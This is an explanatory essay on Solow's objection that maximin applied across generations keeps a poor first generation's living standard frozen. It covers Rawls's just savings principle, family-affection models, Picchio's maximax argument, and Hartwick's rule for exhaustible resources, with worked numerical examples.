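# Solow's objection that maximin between generations freezes the first generation's poverty

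## Why maximin keeps every generation as poor as the first

Maximin ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is, regardless of how everyone else fares. The philosopher John Rawls made the rule famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he applied it to inequalities within a single society. In 1974 the economist Robert Solow applied it to saving, comparing generations instead of people. In a society that starts poor, the first generation is the worst off, and saving would make it worse off still. Maximin therefore rules out saving, so each later generation inherits the same small stock of tools and buildings and remains as poor as the first.

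Rawls had already seen this problem in 1971 and rejected maximin between generations because of it. He wrote in the later edition of his book that the rule would lead to "either no saving at all or not enough saving to improve social circumstances". Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long (2007), in *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity*, quote the remark and note that intergenerational maximin is still called the "Rawlsian criterion". Solow's objection therefore applies to the rule and to anyone who would extend it over time, but not to Rawls's stated view, which gave saving a separate principle.

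That principle was loose. In Solow's description, it balances what people feel they can reasonably ask of their parents against what they are prepared to do for their children. Rawls thought the problem put ethical theory to "severe if not impossible tests". Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, suggests that this difficulty may explain why Rawls wrote so little about it. Solow set the principle aside and applied maximin directly.

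Solow's article shares its title with a working paper he circulated at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources* (1973). It appeared in a journal symposium that Pezzey and Toman (2002), in *The Economics of Sustainability*, trace to the debate over *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book about whether a finite planet could keep supporting industrial growth. Much of the article therefore deals with exhaustible resources, which, like oil, do not renew themselves, but the result about poverty does not depend on them. According to HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice*, a teaching text on the history of economic thought, Jan Tinbergen had alluded to that result as early as 1960. Simmons, in *Intertemporal Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (1975), quotes a blunt summary of it, that an economy that starts in poverty is "doomed to poverty".

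### What the rule compares

Rawls called his version of maximin within a society the difference principle, which requires inequalities to benefit the least advantaged members. He defended it with the original position, an imagined situation in which people choose principles without knowing who they are or which generation they belong to. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, likens their agreement to insurance. People who dislike uncertainty would agree that the more successful should share with the less successful, but not so much that both end up worse off.

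Maximin requires a further step, and Arrow found two arguments for it in Rawls. The first is that extreme caution is reasonable because a whole life is at stake. The second is that the chances of turning out to be any particular person are too ill defined to calculate with. Arrow doubted both. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) then insisted that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and offered reasons for the first that do not rest on the second. Solow's objection does not depend on how maximin is justified, because it concerns what maximin recommends.

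Write u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on for the living standards of an endless series of generations. Under maximin, one such stream is better than another exactly when its lowest level is higher. (Strictly, Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long compare greatest lower bounds, since an endless stream can sink towards a level without ever reaching it.) To apply the rule, we need to know which of two generations lives better but not by how much, because no gain to one generation can make up for a loss to another that is worse off.

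Many streams share the same lowest level, and maximin ranks them equally. The usual fix is leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off generation, then the third, and so on.

### The proof

The argument needs four premises besides the rule itself.

1. Each generation lives for one period, its members all consume the same amount, and their standard of living depends on that consumption alone.
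2. There is one good, which people can eat or use as capital. A stock of capital K yields a net output of F(K), meaning output after the replacement of whatever has worn out, and more capital always yields more output.
3. A generation can consume less than F(K) and add the rest to the stock, which is net saving, or it can consume more than F(K) by eating into the stock.
4. Population and technology stay the same.

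Suppose the first generation inherits a capital stock K₀. If no generation adds to this stock or runs it down, each one consumes the whole output, F(K₀). Economists call a path with equal consumption in every generation a level path. The lowest consumption on this path is therefore F(K₀).

To do as well as the level path, another path would have to let every generation consume at least F(K₀). The first generation could not save, since saving would push its consumption below that level. If it consumes exactly F(K₀), it passes on exactly K₀, and the second generation faces the same choice. So any such path that differs from the level path must include a generation that consumes more than F(K₀), which it can do only by running down the capital stock.

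If this generation leaves only K₀ − d of capital, output falls short of F(K₀) by some gap g. The next generation can then consume F(K₀) only by using up at least g of capital, which leaves a smaller stock and a wider gap for the generation after it. Capital would run out within K₀/g generations, so by then some generation must consume less than F(K₀).

The level path is therefore the only best path under maximin. It is also the only best path under leximin, which differs from maximin only in breaking ties.

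Suppose, for example, that F(K) = 10√K and the first generation inherits 4 units of capital, so that net output is 20. The table compares three choices for the first generation, assuming that every later generation consumes all of its net output.

| First generation's choice | First generation gets | Every later generation gets |
|---|---|---|
| Saves nothing | 20 | 20 |
| Saves 1 | 19 | 22.36 |
| Eats 1 unit of capital | 21 | 17.32 |

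Maximin picks the first row. The third row fails even if the second generation consumes capital to get from 17.32 back to 20. That would use 2.68 of the remaining 3 units of capital, and the third generation, left with 0.32, could not reach 6 even by consuming everything.

People find it hard to accept that maximin rejects the second row. One generation gives up 1 unit, once, and every generation after it gains 2.36. Ten of them together gain more than 23 units, and the generations after those gain too. Maximin gives these gains no weight. It would forbid the same sacrifice even if each later generation gained a thousand units, and it also forbids the first generation to save a hundredth of a unit. This holds whether consumption matters less to the rich than to the poor, or more, because the proof uses only which generation has less.

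Arrow had made a similar objection to maximin within a society. He imagined that medical procedures could keep a few people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that reduced everyone else to poverty, and maximin would apparently require them. Rawls answered that such cases will not arise in practice because societies are "close-knit", meaning that when the better-off do better, the worst-off do too. He reasoned that higher rewards cover the costs of training and encourage better work.

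Arrow thought this plainly false, and cited a tax cut on high incomes paid for by a cut in welfare payments. Within a society it could at least be true, because rich and poor live at the same time and work for one another. Under the premises above, it cannot be true of generations, because the first generation is dead before anything the third earns or invents could reach it. The case that Rawls could dismiss as unrealistic among contemporaries becomes the normal case when the worst-off people are also the earliest.

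Suppose the first generation had saved its unit despite the rule. The second generation would inherit 5 units of capital, and it and all its successors could have 22.36. If maximin applied from then on, the same proof would hold with K₀ = 5, so no generation could save or run down capital. Maximin would thus preserve the gain from the first generation's saving, even though it would have forbidden that saving. It freezes whatever level it starts from, whether that level is poor or rich.

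Solow counted this as one of two serious difficulties with a criterion he otherwise found reasonable for planning over time. Maximin perpetuates poverty unless the initial stock of capital is large enough for a decent life, yet it gives no reason why anybody should have built up that stock. The difficulty has less practical importance for a rich country, which has already done the saving, but it is decisive for a very poor one. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long single out very poor countries as the case in which Rawls found the result wholly unacceptable.

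### Changing the premises

How much of this depends on the stripped-down economy? Some of the premises matter very little.

If each generation is 10 per cent larger than the last, the first generation can no longer invest nothing, because its 4 units of capital per head would shrink to about 3.6 for its children. Maximin now permits investment, but in Solow's analysis only enough to give the additional people as much capital per worker as there was at the start. In the example, that takes 0.4 units per head, which leaves the first generation 19.6 to consume. Every later generation also sets aside 0.4 for its larger successor, so the total capital stock grows without limit while consumption per head stays at 19.6.

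Having more than one kind of capital makes more of a difference. Simmons points out that a generation can then save in one form while running down another, so zero saving in every asset is no longer the only way to spare the first generation. Suppose output is 10√(MB), where M is machines and B is buildings, and people can turn one into the other freely. A generation that inherits 1 unit of machines and 9 of buildings produces 30. Because it has far too many buildings, it can consume 3.33 units of them as well as its output, for a total of 33.33. If it then splits the remaining 6.67 units of capital equally between machines and buildings, its successors can also produce 33.33. Every generation can therefore consume more than the 30 it would get if the first left its capital unchanged.

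Simmons claims that maximin holds both stocks fixed in a model of this type, which cannot be right when the starting mix is as lopsided as this one. But maximin allows net saving only to correct the inherited imbalance, and rules it out again once the mix is right.

Technical progress, the other difficulty Solow remarked on, makes maximin's prescription worse, even though it makes later generations richer without any sacrifice by the first. Suppose output is 10√K for the first generation and, thanks to an invention that costs nothing, 12√K for all later ones. If the first generation saves nothing, it gets 20 and its successors get 24. Because the first generation is then the worst off, maximin requires it to consume capital until the two levels meet. This happens when it has consumed about 0.95 of its 4 units, and every generation then gets about 20.95.

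Under the earlier assumptions, maximin left the capital stock unchanged. Here, the first generation runs down almost a quarter of the stock to gain 0.95 for itself, and every later generation loses about 3.05. Solow thought maximin foolishly cautious in these circumstances, where the population is stationary and technical progress never ends.

A defender of maximin might point out that capital such as machinery cannot be turned back into consumption, but this only partly answers the objection. If it cannot, the first generation stays at 20 and its successors get 24, which maximin allows. But people can still use up their capital gradually by leaving worn-out machines unreplaced and consuming the output that would have gone into replacing them. Even where they cannot do this, later generations are better off only because the first lacks the means to use up its capital. Leximin would still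 forbid the second generation, at 24, to save for the third, although maximin alone would allow it because the lowest level stays at 20 either way.

The argument depends most on the premise that savers get nothing back. Possible returns include affection for one's descendants, which Rawls relied on in 1971, and material repayment. Phelps and Riley (1978), in *Rawlsian Growth*, studied generations whose lives overlap. According to HET Website, people in their model can get back part of what they saved when young once they are old, so the just amount of net saving need not be zero.

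We can adapt the earlier numbers to show how. Suppose each generation works when young, lives on into the working years of the next, and is judged by its total lifetime consumption. The first generation saves 1 and consumes 19. The second produces 22.36 and pays 1.68 of it to the first, whose lifetime total rises to 20.68. If every later generation pays 1.68 when young and receives 1.68 when old, each ends up with 22.36. Even a last generation, which pays but never receives, would have 20.68. The lowest total is then 20.68 rather than the old level of 20, so saving is now better than not saving under maximin.

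Later generations in this example also live better than the first, but maximin by itself does not preserve this progress. As long as the first generation is worse off than the others, maximin favours a larger payment to it. In a chain without a last generation, a payment of 3.36 would raise the first generation to 22.36 as well, so all generations would again be equally well off, though better off than before. Later generations can stay ahead of the first only if something stops the young from paying more.

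In *Progress and conservation under Rawls's maximin principle* (2002), Silvestre derives two conditions that must hold for progress to be compatible with maximin when people are "nonaltruistic", meaning that old people always lose when consumption goods pass from them to the young and gain when goods pass the other way. First, there must be a limit on what the young can transfer to the old. Second, there must be a positive externality between generations that works through some stock. Roughly, what one generation builds up or leaves standing must benefit another directly, outside any payment between them.

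Both conditions are necessary for progress, but meeting them does not guarantee it. Silvestre also finds that, under mild assumptions, maximin makes conservation incompatible with progress, a result the simple model could not have shown. He counts this as a drawback of the principle.

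## Rawls's savings principle and the first generation

Rawls avoided the freeze by first setting how much each generation must save, and only then applying the difference principle. Under his just savings principle, a society passes through two stages. In the accumulation stage, each generation adds to the capital it inherited, at a rate that is low while people are poor and rises as saving becomes easier. This stage ends when just institutions are secure. In the steady-state stage, each generation need only maintain those institutions and the capital that supports them, so net saving may fall to zero.

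Rawls's savings principle sets a modest target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* interprets it as a threshold, requiring present people to save only as much as their successors need "to establish and to preserve a just basic structure over time". Rawls thought a just society did not have to wait for a high standard of living, and suspected that great wealth would hinder it.

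Rawls also ranked his principles strictly, with basic liberties and fair opportunity first, then saving, and then the difference principle. As Picchio explains, a generation therefore may not raise the incomes of its poorest members in ways that undermine just institutions for its successors. It also may not speed up accumulation by ordering people into more productive jobs, because free choice of occupation outranks saving.

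The earlier economy has a net output of 10√K and inherits 4 units of capital, so its first generation produces 20. Suppose just institutions require an output of 30, and so 9 units of capital. If the savings principle requires the first generation to save 1, the difference principle governs only how its members share the remaining 19. Its poorest members might have done better if the full 20 were shared, but the savings principle takes priority over the difference principle.

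Rawls's description leaves open how fast this society should get from 4 units to 9. Both plans below fit it, since in each the share of output saved rises until the society reaches the threshold.

| Generation | Faster plan: saves | Faster plan: consumes | Slower plan: saves | Slower plan: consumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 19 | 0.5 | 19.5 |
| Second | 1.5 | 20.86 | 1 | 20.21 |
| Third | 2.5 | 23.00 | 1.5 | 21.95 |
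| Fourth | 0 | 30 | 2 | 24.46 |
| Fifth and later | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The faster plan secures just institutions one generation sooner, but the first generation gives up twice as much. Rawls doubted that anyone could work out a definite savings rate. He hoped only to rule out extremes, such as heavy sacrifices by the poor for the sake of much richer descendants.

The ranking prevents the freeze only if the parties in the original position would agree to it, and Rawls found it surprisingly hard to show that they would.

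### Saving out of affection

Rawls assumed that the parties are all alive at the same time but do not know when, and that each looks after their own interests. Earlier generations have either saved or not, and nothing the parties agree to can change what they inherit. Saving would leave them with less whichever generation they belong to, so self-interest alone, without maximin, leads them to refuse to save.

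One possible solution is to include every generation in the original position, but Rawls thought that this would "stretch fantasy too far". Hubin (1976), in *Justice and Future Generations*, called Rawls's dividing line somewhat arbitrary, since an assembly of everyone now alive is already a fantasy. Brandstedt (2016), in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position*, gives a better reason for excluding future people: the assembly's decisions would affect who comes to exist, so some of its members would be voting on their own existence.

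In 1971 Rawls instead changed what the parties want, supposing that they represent family lines and care about their immediate descendants. This gives even the first generation a motive to save, because it too has children.

The philosopher Jane English objected in 1977, in a passage that Picchio quotes, that Rawls had built the solution "into the premises of the theory" when the theory was supposed to justify it. Arrow asked why the parties should have family feeling but not national or tribal loyalty, or envy. He also pointed out that if concern for the future rests on family ties alone, only people with children should pay for schools and public construction. Brandstedt adds that a society that neglected its descendants would seem callous, but not obviously unfair.

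Economists meanwhile took the suggestion literally and built it into maximin. Arrow did so in a separate paper of 1973, and Partha Dasgupta followed in 1974. Suga and Udagawa (2007), in *Axiomatic Re-examination of the Maximin Principle in Arrow-Dasgupta Economy*, set out their model. Each generation eats part of a stock of goods, and the rest grows by a fixed factor γ before the next generation receives it. In the simplest case, a generation's welfare is

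W = U(own consumption) + β × U(next generation's consumption),

where U measures the satisfaction from consumption and β, which is at most 1, is the weight a parent gives to the child's satisfaction. Arrow assumed that γβ is greater than 1. A parent who consumes as much as the child will then gains more from passing on a little extra than from eating it.

Maximin now permits saving, but Arrow proved that consumption should then follow a strange saw-tooth pattern, rising for as many generations as each one's concern covers, then dropping back and rising again. Suppose that γ is 2, β is 0.8, U is the natural logarithm and the initial stock is 24. A level path would give every generation 12, since the 12 left over would double to 24. The maximin path gives the first generation 10, the second 16, the third 10, the fourth 16, and so on. The first generation prefers this to the level path, with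 welfare of 4.52 instead of 4.47, because it benefits from its child's consumption of 16. Since it does not care about its grandchild, the child consumes everything the first generation added to the stock.

Arrow wrote, as HET Website quotes him, that it was "at least questionable" whether the pattern matched "any intuitive idea of justice". Suga and Udagawa point out that later generations also have reason to abandon the plan. In the example, the second generation inherits 28. If it applies maximin afresh to itself and its successors, it should eat only 11.67 and leave more for its child. But the first generation saved so that its child could have 16. If that child eats only 11.67, the first generation's welfare falls to 4.27, which is worse than if it had never saved.

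According to HET Website, Guillermo Calvo showed in 1978 that Arrow and Dasgupta had modelled family feeling wrongly. Their parents value what the child consumes but ignore the child's own concern for the grandchild. Calvo made each generation's welfare include the whole welfare of the next:

Wₜ = U(cₜ) + bWₜ₊₁,

where cₜ is the consumption of generation t and b is a weight below 1. Since Wₜ₊₁ includes Wₜ₊₂ in turn, a parent indirectly cares about every later generation, with weights b, b², b³ and so on. Broken plans are still possible, but Calvo proved that a standard growth model has a solution that later generations would keep to.

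The problem came back when economists added an exhaustible resource. Asheim (1988), in *Rawlsian Intergenerational Justice as a Markov-Perfect Equilibrium in a Resource Technology*, found that later generations would depart from the maximin plan for some initial stocks. He therefore treats the generations as players in a game and looks for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each generation does the best it can given how later ones will respond. Under one assumption, he found that such an equilibrium exists and is unique except in special cases. This makes the plan credible, but it does not show that justice requires anyone to save.

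Calvo's version can be applied to the 10√K economy, starting from 4 units of capital. A very small amount saved by the first generation raises every later generation's consumption by about 2.5 times that amount. The first generation therefore wants to save if 2.5 × (b + b² + b³ + …) is greater than 1, which means that b must exceed 2/7, or about 0.29. If parents care less than that, maximin freezes the economy again. English's objection is therefore right about the mathematics too, because whether the first generation must save depends on a number that the theory assumes.

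The form of the affection matters as well as its strength. HET Website gives the example of a father who values each slice of cake his son eats at, say, a fifth less than a slice he eats himself. If he maximises the total value, he keeps the larger share, but if he maximises the lower of the two values, he must give his son five-ninths of the cake to make up for the undervaluation.

Family feeling is also hard to reconcile with Rawls's view that discounting future welfare is wrong because it lets the living exploit their place in time. Arrow pointed out that when parents care more about themselves than about their children, the effect is much the same as discounting.

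### What each generation would ask of its predecessors

Rawls later gave up the family-line assumption. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the parties are again indifferent to other generations, but they may agree only to a savings principle that they "must want all previous generations to have followed". A party that proposes to save nothing must therefore want its predecessors to have saved nothing either, and would inherit very little. Rawls credited the idea to Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, and noted that English had reached it independently.

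Brandstedt doubts that this condition is much less ad hoc than the family ties. Rawls's other conditions on the original position are general, but this one serves only to produce saving. It also requires the parties to have a particular desire about the past. Brandstedt would instead add "sustainability of values" to the list of things everyone needs whatever their aims. Cancer research and religious traditions, for instance, lose much of their point if nobody will carry them on. This is a good reason not to ruin one's successors, but it does not obviously require a poor generation to make later ones richer, because projects can also continue on a level path, where each generation passes on all the capital it received.

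The condition about predecessors has a more basic weakness. It relies on what people would lose if earlier generations had not saved, and the first generation would lose nothing. It can want all previous generations to have saved any amount, because there were none. If it then follows the rule, it makes a sacrifice and receives nothing in return. This is the first-generation problem, and Picchio argues that Rawls cannot avoid it by assuming that the parties live later, since they are not supposed to know when they live. If they prepare for the worst case, they will imagine being first and choose to save nothing.

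Attas (2009), in *A Transgenerational Difference Principle*, treats the savings principle as a clause within the full difference principle. According to Picchio, Attas considers the first-generation problem contrived because the losses arise when a society moves from an unjust situation without saving to a just one with saving. On this view, the losses belong to the theory of transition, not to the principles for a society that is already just.

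Picchio replies that just institutions are not secure until the accumulation stage ends, so this would make the whole stage a transition, and the difference principle would not apply during any of it. Moving the problem to another part of the theory also leaves it unsolved, because the people who start the saving still need a reason to accept the sacrifice. Assuming that every generation obeys the rules does not help either, since Brandstedt observes that Rawls had assumed this from the beginning and the parties still had no reason to save.

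### Picchio's bet on the best case

Picchio accepts that the parties might belong to the first generation but argues that they would take that risk. The table gives his illustrative levels of income and wealth, including those for two further plans he considers.

| Plan | First generation | Second | Third | Later | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two-stage saving | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
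| Positive saving | 1 | 3 | 4 | Y, above 5 | Y |
| Aggressive saving | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Y*, above Y |

Maximin ranks no saving above Rawls's two-stage plan, because the lowest figure is 2 without saving and 1 under the plan. But Rawls thought maximin was a sensible rule for choice only when people cannot estimate probabilities, have little to gain above what maximin guarantees, and would risk an outcome they could hardly accept if they chose otherwise. Picchio agrees that the parties cannot estimate probabilities, since they do not know how many generations there will be. He thinks, however, that the other two conditions fail, because the parties could gain a lot by saving and the savings principle keeps the burden on the first generation light.

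He therefore replaces maximin with maximax, which picks the option with the best possible outcome. The best outcome is 5 under the two-stage plan and 2 without saving, so the parties choose to save.

The weak point is the claim that the first generation's burden is light. In Picchio's figures its standard of living falls by half, and Solow's objection concerned a generation that was already poor. A very low savings rate would ease this, but the poorer the first generation is, the harder it is to defend a further loss as acceptable. The case for maximax is therefore weakest in the societies that maximin would keep poor.

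Picchio also concludes that parties using maximax would choose endless growth, although the amount saved might become very small in a rich society. Rawls had said explicitly that justice does not require endless growth. If the parties can choose positive saving, under which every generation adds to the capital stock, their best case rises from 5 to Y. The third generation gets 4 instead of 5, but this does not affect the choice because maximax compares only the best cases.

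An anonymous referee pointed out to Picchio that the same reasoning favours a much worse plan. Under aggressive saving, every generation except the last stays at 1, and the last receives the proceeds. Maximax selects this plan because Y* is the highest figure in the table.

Picchio answers that the parties can imagine being the first generation but not the last. Rawls describes society as cooperation from one generation to the next. People can find out that they are starting such a society, but except in extraordinary circumstances they cannot know that nobody will follow them.

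The argument still fails. Picchio assumes that the number of generations is indefinite but finite. If each generation is richer than the one before, the last is the best off, so parties who cannot imagine being last cannot imagine the best case, which maximax requires them to improve.

A plan can have the same objectionable shape even without a last generation. Suppose each of the first four generations in the 10√K economy consumes only 19 and saves everything else it produces. The fifth then inherits about 42 units of capital, and it and all later generations can consume about 64.8. If the fifth generation makes the same sacrifice, those after it can consume even more. Under maximax, another delay is always better, so there is no date at which people may stop sacrificing.

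Picchio also argues that aggressive saving is unfair. Under positive saving, every generation after the first receives something and passes on more, whereas aggressive saving lets the last generation take everything without passing anything on. He objects to the two-stage plan on similar grounds, because people in the steady state benefit from earlier sacrifices without making comparable ones. This is a more convincing reason to reject the aggressive plan than the claim about what the parties can imagine, but it doesn't help the first generation, which receives no benefit to pass on.

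### Whether saving should stop

Gaspart and Gosseries (2007), in *Are generational savings unjust?*, take almost the opposite view from Picchio. They argue from maximin that once a society reaches the steady state, net saving is in principle as unfair as running capital down, although they allow exceptions. Maximin therefore keeps the economy at 30, as it did at 20, but this is far easier to accept at 30 because just institutions are secure. Attas is more lenient and would allow further saving if it benefits the least advantaged.

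For the accumulation stage, Gaspart and Gosseries rely on the priority of equal basic liberties over income. This suggests a better answer to the first-generation problem than a gamble on being born late. If later generations need more capital to secure their liberties, and the first gives up only income to provide it, the later generations' claim takes priority. This argument doesn't require anyone to care about their descendants.

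However, Rawls did not give liberty this priority at every level of wealth. In a passage that Arrow quotes, he wrote that people would not trade liberty for economic gain, "at least not once a certain level of wealth has been attained". A society in the accumulation stage may not have reached that level, so the priority of liberty may not yet apply to the generation whose sacrifice it is meant to justify.

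If liberty cannot justify the first generation's sacrifice, the size of the gains to later people might. Wall (2003), in *Just Savings and the Difference Principle*, argues that this justification would undermine the difference principle. He traces Rawls's savings principle to prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to worse-off people, but that a large enough benefit to better-off people can outweigh a loss to the worse off. Anyone who accepts such trade-offs between generations needs a reason to reject them among contemporaries, as the difference principle does. Wall concludes that we should either adopt a less egalitarian principle within societies or treat the difference principle as what prioritarianism recommends when certain facts hold.

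Picchio rejects the comparison because he thinks the difference principle rests on reciprocity, the idea that people who cooperate should all benefit. Reciprocity explains why contemporaries must not sacrifice their poorest members for a larger total, but it cannot explain why the first generation should save, since nobody will repay it.

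## Exhaustible resources and sustainability

In an economy that runs on oil or another exhaustible resource, a generation that passes on every machine it inherited still leaves its successors worse off, because it has used up some of the oil. Maximin therefore requires each generation to invest enough to make up for what it extracts. This investment only offsets the depletion, so it is not net saving, which maximin still forbids.

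Exhaustible resources made maximin more attractive to economists. If a resource can run out, later generations are at risk, and maximin protects them. Otherwise, the rule only protects early generations from sacrificing for richer successors.

### Solow's model

Solow held technology and population constant, since he thought it ridiculous to assume endless exponential population growth in a world of finite resources. Output in each year is

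Q = K^a R^b,

where K is capital, R is the amount of the resource extracted that year, and a and b are positive numbers that add up to at most 1. Raising capital by 1 per cent raises output by about a per cent, and b does the same job for the resource. Capital does not wear out, extraction costs nothing, and all extraction from now on must come out of a finite stock S. People consume part of the output and invest the rest.

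People cannot produce anything without the resource, however much capital they have, but a large capital stock lets them produce the same output with very little of it. Holding output at Q takes Q^(1/b) / K^(a/b) units of the resource a year, so extraction can shrink as capital K grows. Consumption can last forever if total extraction never exceeds the resource stock S.

If people invest a fixed amount every year, yearly extraction eventually falls roughly in line with 1/t^(a/b), where t is time in years, so total extraction stays finite only if a is greater than b. If the two are equal, extraction falls like 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of that series eventually passes any limit. Solow proved the result except when a equals b. *Characterizing the Sustainability Problem in an Exhaustible Resource Model* (Mitra, Asheim and colleagues, 2012) gives a more general test that also covers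 that case. When a does not exceed b, no positive level of consumption can last forever. Maximin then gives no guidance, because the greatest lower bound of consumption is zero on every path, including one on which people consume nothing from the start.

When a exceeds b, the remaining question is how much to invest. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources*, Hartwick (1976) showed that an efficient path keeps consumption per head constant if it invests exactly the current resource rents. Economists call this Hartwick's rule, after the version he published in 1977. The path with the highest constant consumption follows from the rule in four steps.

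1. An extra unit of the resource adds bQ/R to output, so the rent on R units is bQ. People invest bQ and consume (1 − b)Q. If consumption is constant, so is output, and capital grows by bQ every year.
2. Each unit of new capital therefore uses up R/(bQ) units of the resource, which equals Q^((1−b)/b) / (b K^(a/b)).
3. As capital grows from its initial level without limit, total extraction comes to Q^((1−b)/b) / ((a − b) K^((a−b)/b)), where K is now the initial capital stock.
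4. The highest level path uses the whole resource, so this total equals S. Solving for Q and multiplying by 1 − b gives consumption of (1 − b) × ((a − b)S)^(b/(1−b)) × K^((a−b)/(1−b)).

With a = 1/2 and b = 1/4, the formula reduces to 0.75(KS/4)^(1/3). An economy that starts with 4 units of capital (K) and 8 units of the resource (S) produces 2 units a year, invests 0.5 and consumes 1.5 forever.

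| Year | Capital | Resource left | Yearly extraction | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 16 | 2 | 0.06 | 1.5 |
| 56 | 32 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.5 |

Each time capital doubles, the remaining resource halves. If people consumed 1.5 and invested nothing, they would need only 0.32 units of the resource a year at first, but it would run out after about 25 years and output would stop.

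No other plan can sustain consumption above 1.5. Mitra and colleagues explain that this is because, for any given consumption and capital stock, the extraction rate under Hartwick's rule adds the most capital per unit of resource used. In the first year, extracting 1 unit adds 0.5 to capital after people have consumed their 1.5. Extracting half a unit would add only 0.36 per unit extracted, and extracting 2 units would add only 0.44 per unit.

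Investing the rents makes consumption sustainable only if the level of consumption also fits the stocks. The same economy could produce 4, invest the rents of 1 and consume 3, which satisfies Hartwick's rule. But it would have to extract the resource at a rate of 16 a year, and the stock would be gone in just over half a year.

An economy with 32 units of capital and the same 8 units of the resource can consume 3 forever. The initial stocks fix everyone's standard of living, as they did in the economy without resources. The country that starts with 4 units of capital must invest a quarter of its output every year, and its people never consume more than 1.5.

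### The capacity to be as well off as we are

In 1991 Solow returned to the subject, by then fashionably called "sustainability", in a lecture at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. In *Sustainability*, he rejected a UNESCO definition under which every generation should leave water, air and soil as pure as it found them. Taken literally, this would rule out mining, roads and dams, and he doubted that he would be better off if he had found the world as the Iroquois left it. He proposed instead that we leave to the future "the option or the capacity to be as well off as we are".

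Solow offered Hartwick's rule as a practical but approximate way to meet this obligation. He complained, for example, that Britain had spent its North Sea oil proceeds on consumption and unemployment, while Norway had tried hard to invest a large part of its own, though he did not know how well it had succeeded. He also wanted the United States to add up its resource rents in the national accounts, so that people could check whether the country was investing at least that much.

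Unlike maximin, this obligation allows a poor generation to save for its descendants. It sets only a minimum for what each generation leaves behind, and Solow said that people fond of their great-grandchildren might want to do better. But it does not require saving from a poor generation, which can meet the obligation by passing on the capacity to be as poor as it was.

Solow accepted this implication for the past. Our ancestors were considerably poorer than we are, yet they saved a lot and built railways. He thought they had probably been "excessively generous" to us, and that it would have been fair for them to save a little less and enjoy a little more. In 1974 he had objected that maximin gave nobody a reason to build up the initial capital. Now he suggested that the people who built it up had done more than fairness required. The two remarks are compatible, since we can be glad of a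 gift that nobody owed us, but the second makes it harder to treat the freeze as simply unjust.

Solow raised what he called a paradox. People who worry about sustainability because future generations may get less than their share should also ask whether anyone is getting less now. But today's poor want consumption, not investment, and helping them leaves less to invest for the future. Solow's example was Chinese coal. He asked his audience how they would tell the Chinese, given China's standard of living, not to burn it because the carbon dioxide might harm somebody in 50 or 100 years. He saw no intellectual difficulty in resolving the conflict, but said he did not have "the vaguest notion" of how to do it in practice.

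### What capital cannot replace

All this assumes that produced capital can replace natural resources. Solow chose his production function with that in mind. If substitution is any easier than his function allows, within the standard family of such functions, people can produce without the resource and the problem disappears. If it is any harder, output per unit of the resource has a limit that no amount of capital can raise. Suppose the limit is 10. A stock of 8 units can then yield at most 80 units of output, so an economy producing 2 a year would last at most 40 years.

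Cairns, Del Campo and Martinet (2017), in *Sustainability of an Economy Relying on Two Reproducible Assets*, find that when two assets are complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other, sustainability depends entirely on the limiting one, and more of the plentiful asset does not help. Critics of exchanging capital for nature think that some natural stocks are limiting in this way.

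Solow answered in the lecture that we owe the future no particular thing. He saw no need to feel guilty about using up aluminium if we leave behind other materials that serve the same purpose, and we could also provide knowledge in exchange instead of a physical object. He did not claim that everything has a substitute. A landscape or a species may be worth preserving for its own sake, but he thought people should argue for it on those grounds and not "under the heading of sustainability".

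That works for a landscape that people love but could live without, but less well for a stock that production depends on. Mitra and colleagues point out that the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide without serious climate change is, over the very long run, an exhaustible resource. If nothing can substitute for it, then preserving the general capacity to be well off requires preserving this particular stock, and Solow's two kinds of argument lead to the same duty.

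Later economists have tried to build such limits into the goal. Martinet (2007), in *Maximizing minimal rights for sustainability*, defines minimal rights for every generation, which can include a minimum level of consumption and the preservation of natural resources. Each right has its own threshold, so extra consumption cannot make up for a resource that falls below its threshold. Gerlagh (2017), in *Generous Sustainability*, retains maximin welfare but requires that it never decline. Applied to the climate, his conditions rule out emissions that irreversibly damage a natural system that some group of people consistently values.

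### The maximin value as a gauge

The poverty objection may not count against maximin if nobody has to follow it. In *An Environmental-Economic Measure of Sustainable Development*, Cairns and Martinet (2013) propose measuring where an economy stands by its maximin value, the highest living standard that the present stocks could secure for every generation from now on. Society can pursue any goal, and its development is sustainable at a given time as long as the maximin value is not falling.

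In the worked economy, the maximin value is 0.75(KS/4)^(1/3), so it rises whenever capital, K, grows by a larger percentage than the resource, S, shrinks. On the level path, capital grows at a rate of 12.5 per cent in the first year and the resource shrinks at the same rate, so the value stays at 1.5.

If the people of the first year consume 1 instead of 1.5 and invest the difference, while extracting as much as before, the maximin value rises to about 1.56, and everyone after them can consume that much forever. Maximin as a goal would forbid this, but the maximin value can still be used to measure the improvement.

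Cairns and Martinet prove that outside special cases the maximin value can rise only if present welfare is below it. The maximin value is the highest level of welfare that the present generation and all later ones can have. If people were living above it while it was rising, they and all their successors could have more than it, which contradicts the definition. If they were living exactly at it, they could usually move a little from investment to consumption, and the same contradiction would follow. The exception is an economy in which people have no way to raise their present welfare slightly.

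Growth out of poverty therefore requires a sacrifice that takes people below the level at which maximin would have kept them. *Intergenerational geometric transfers of income* (2026) cites Epstein's 1986 description of this choice as a dilemma between development and equity. The theorem shows that there is little room to avoid the dilemma.

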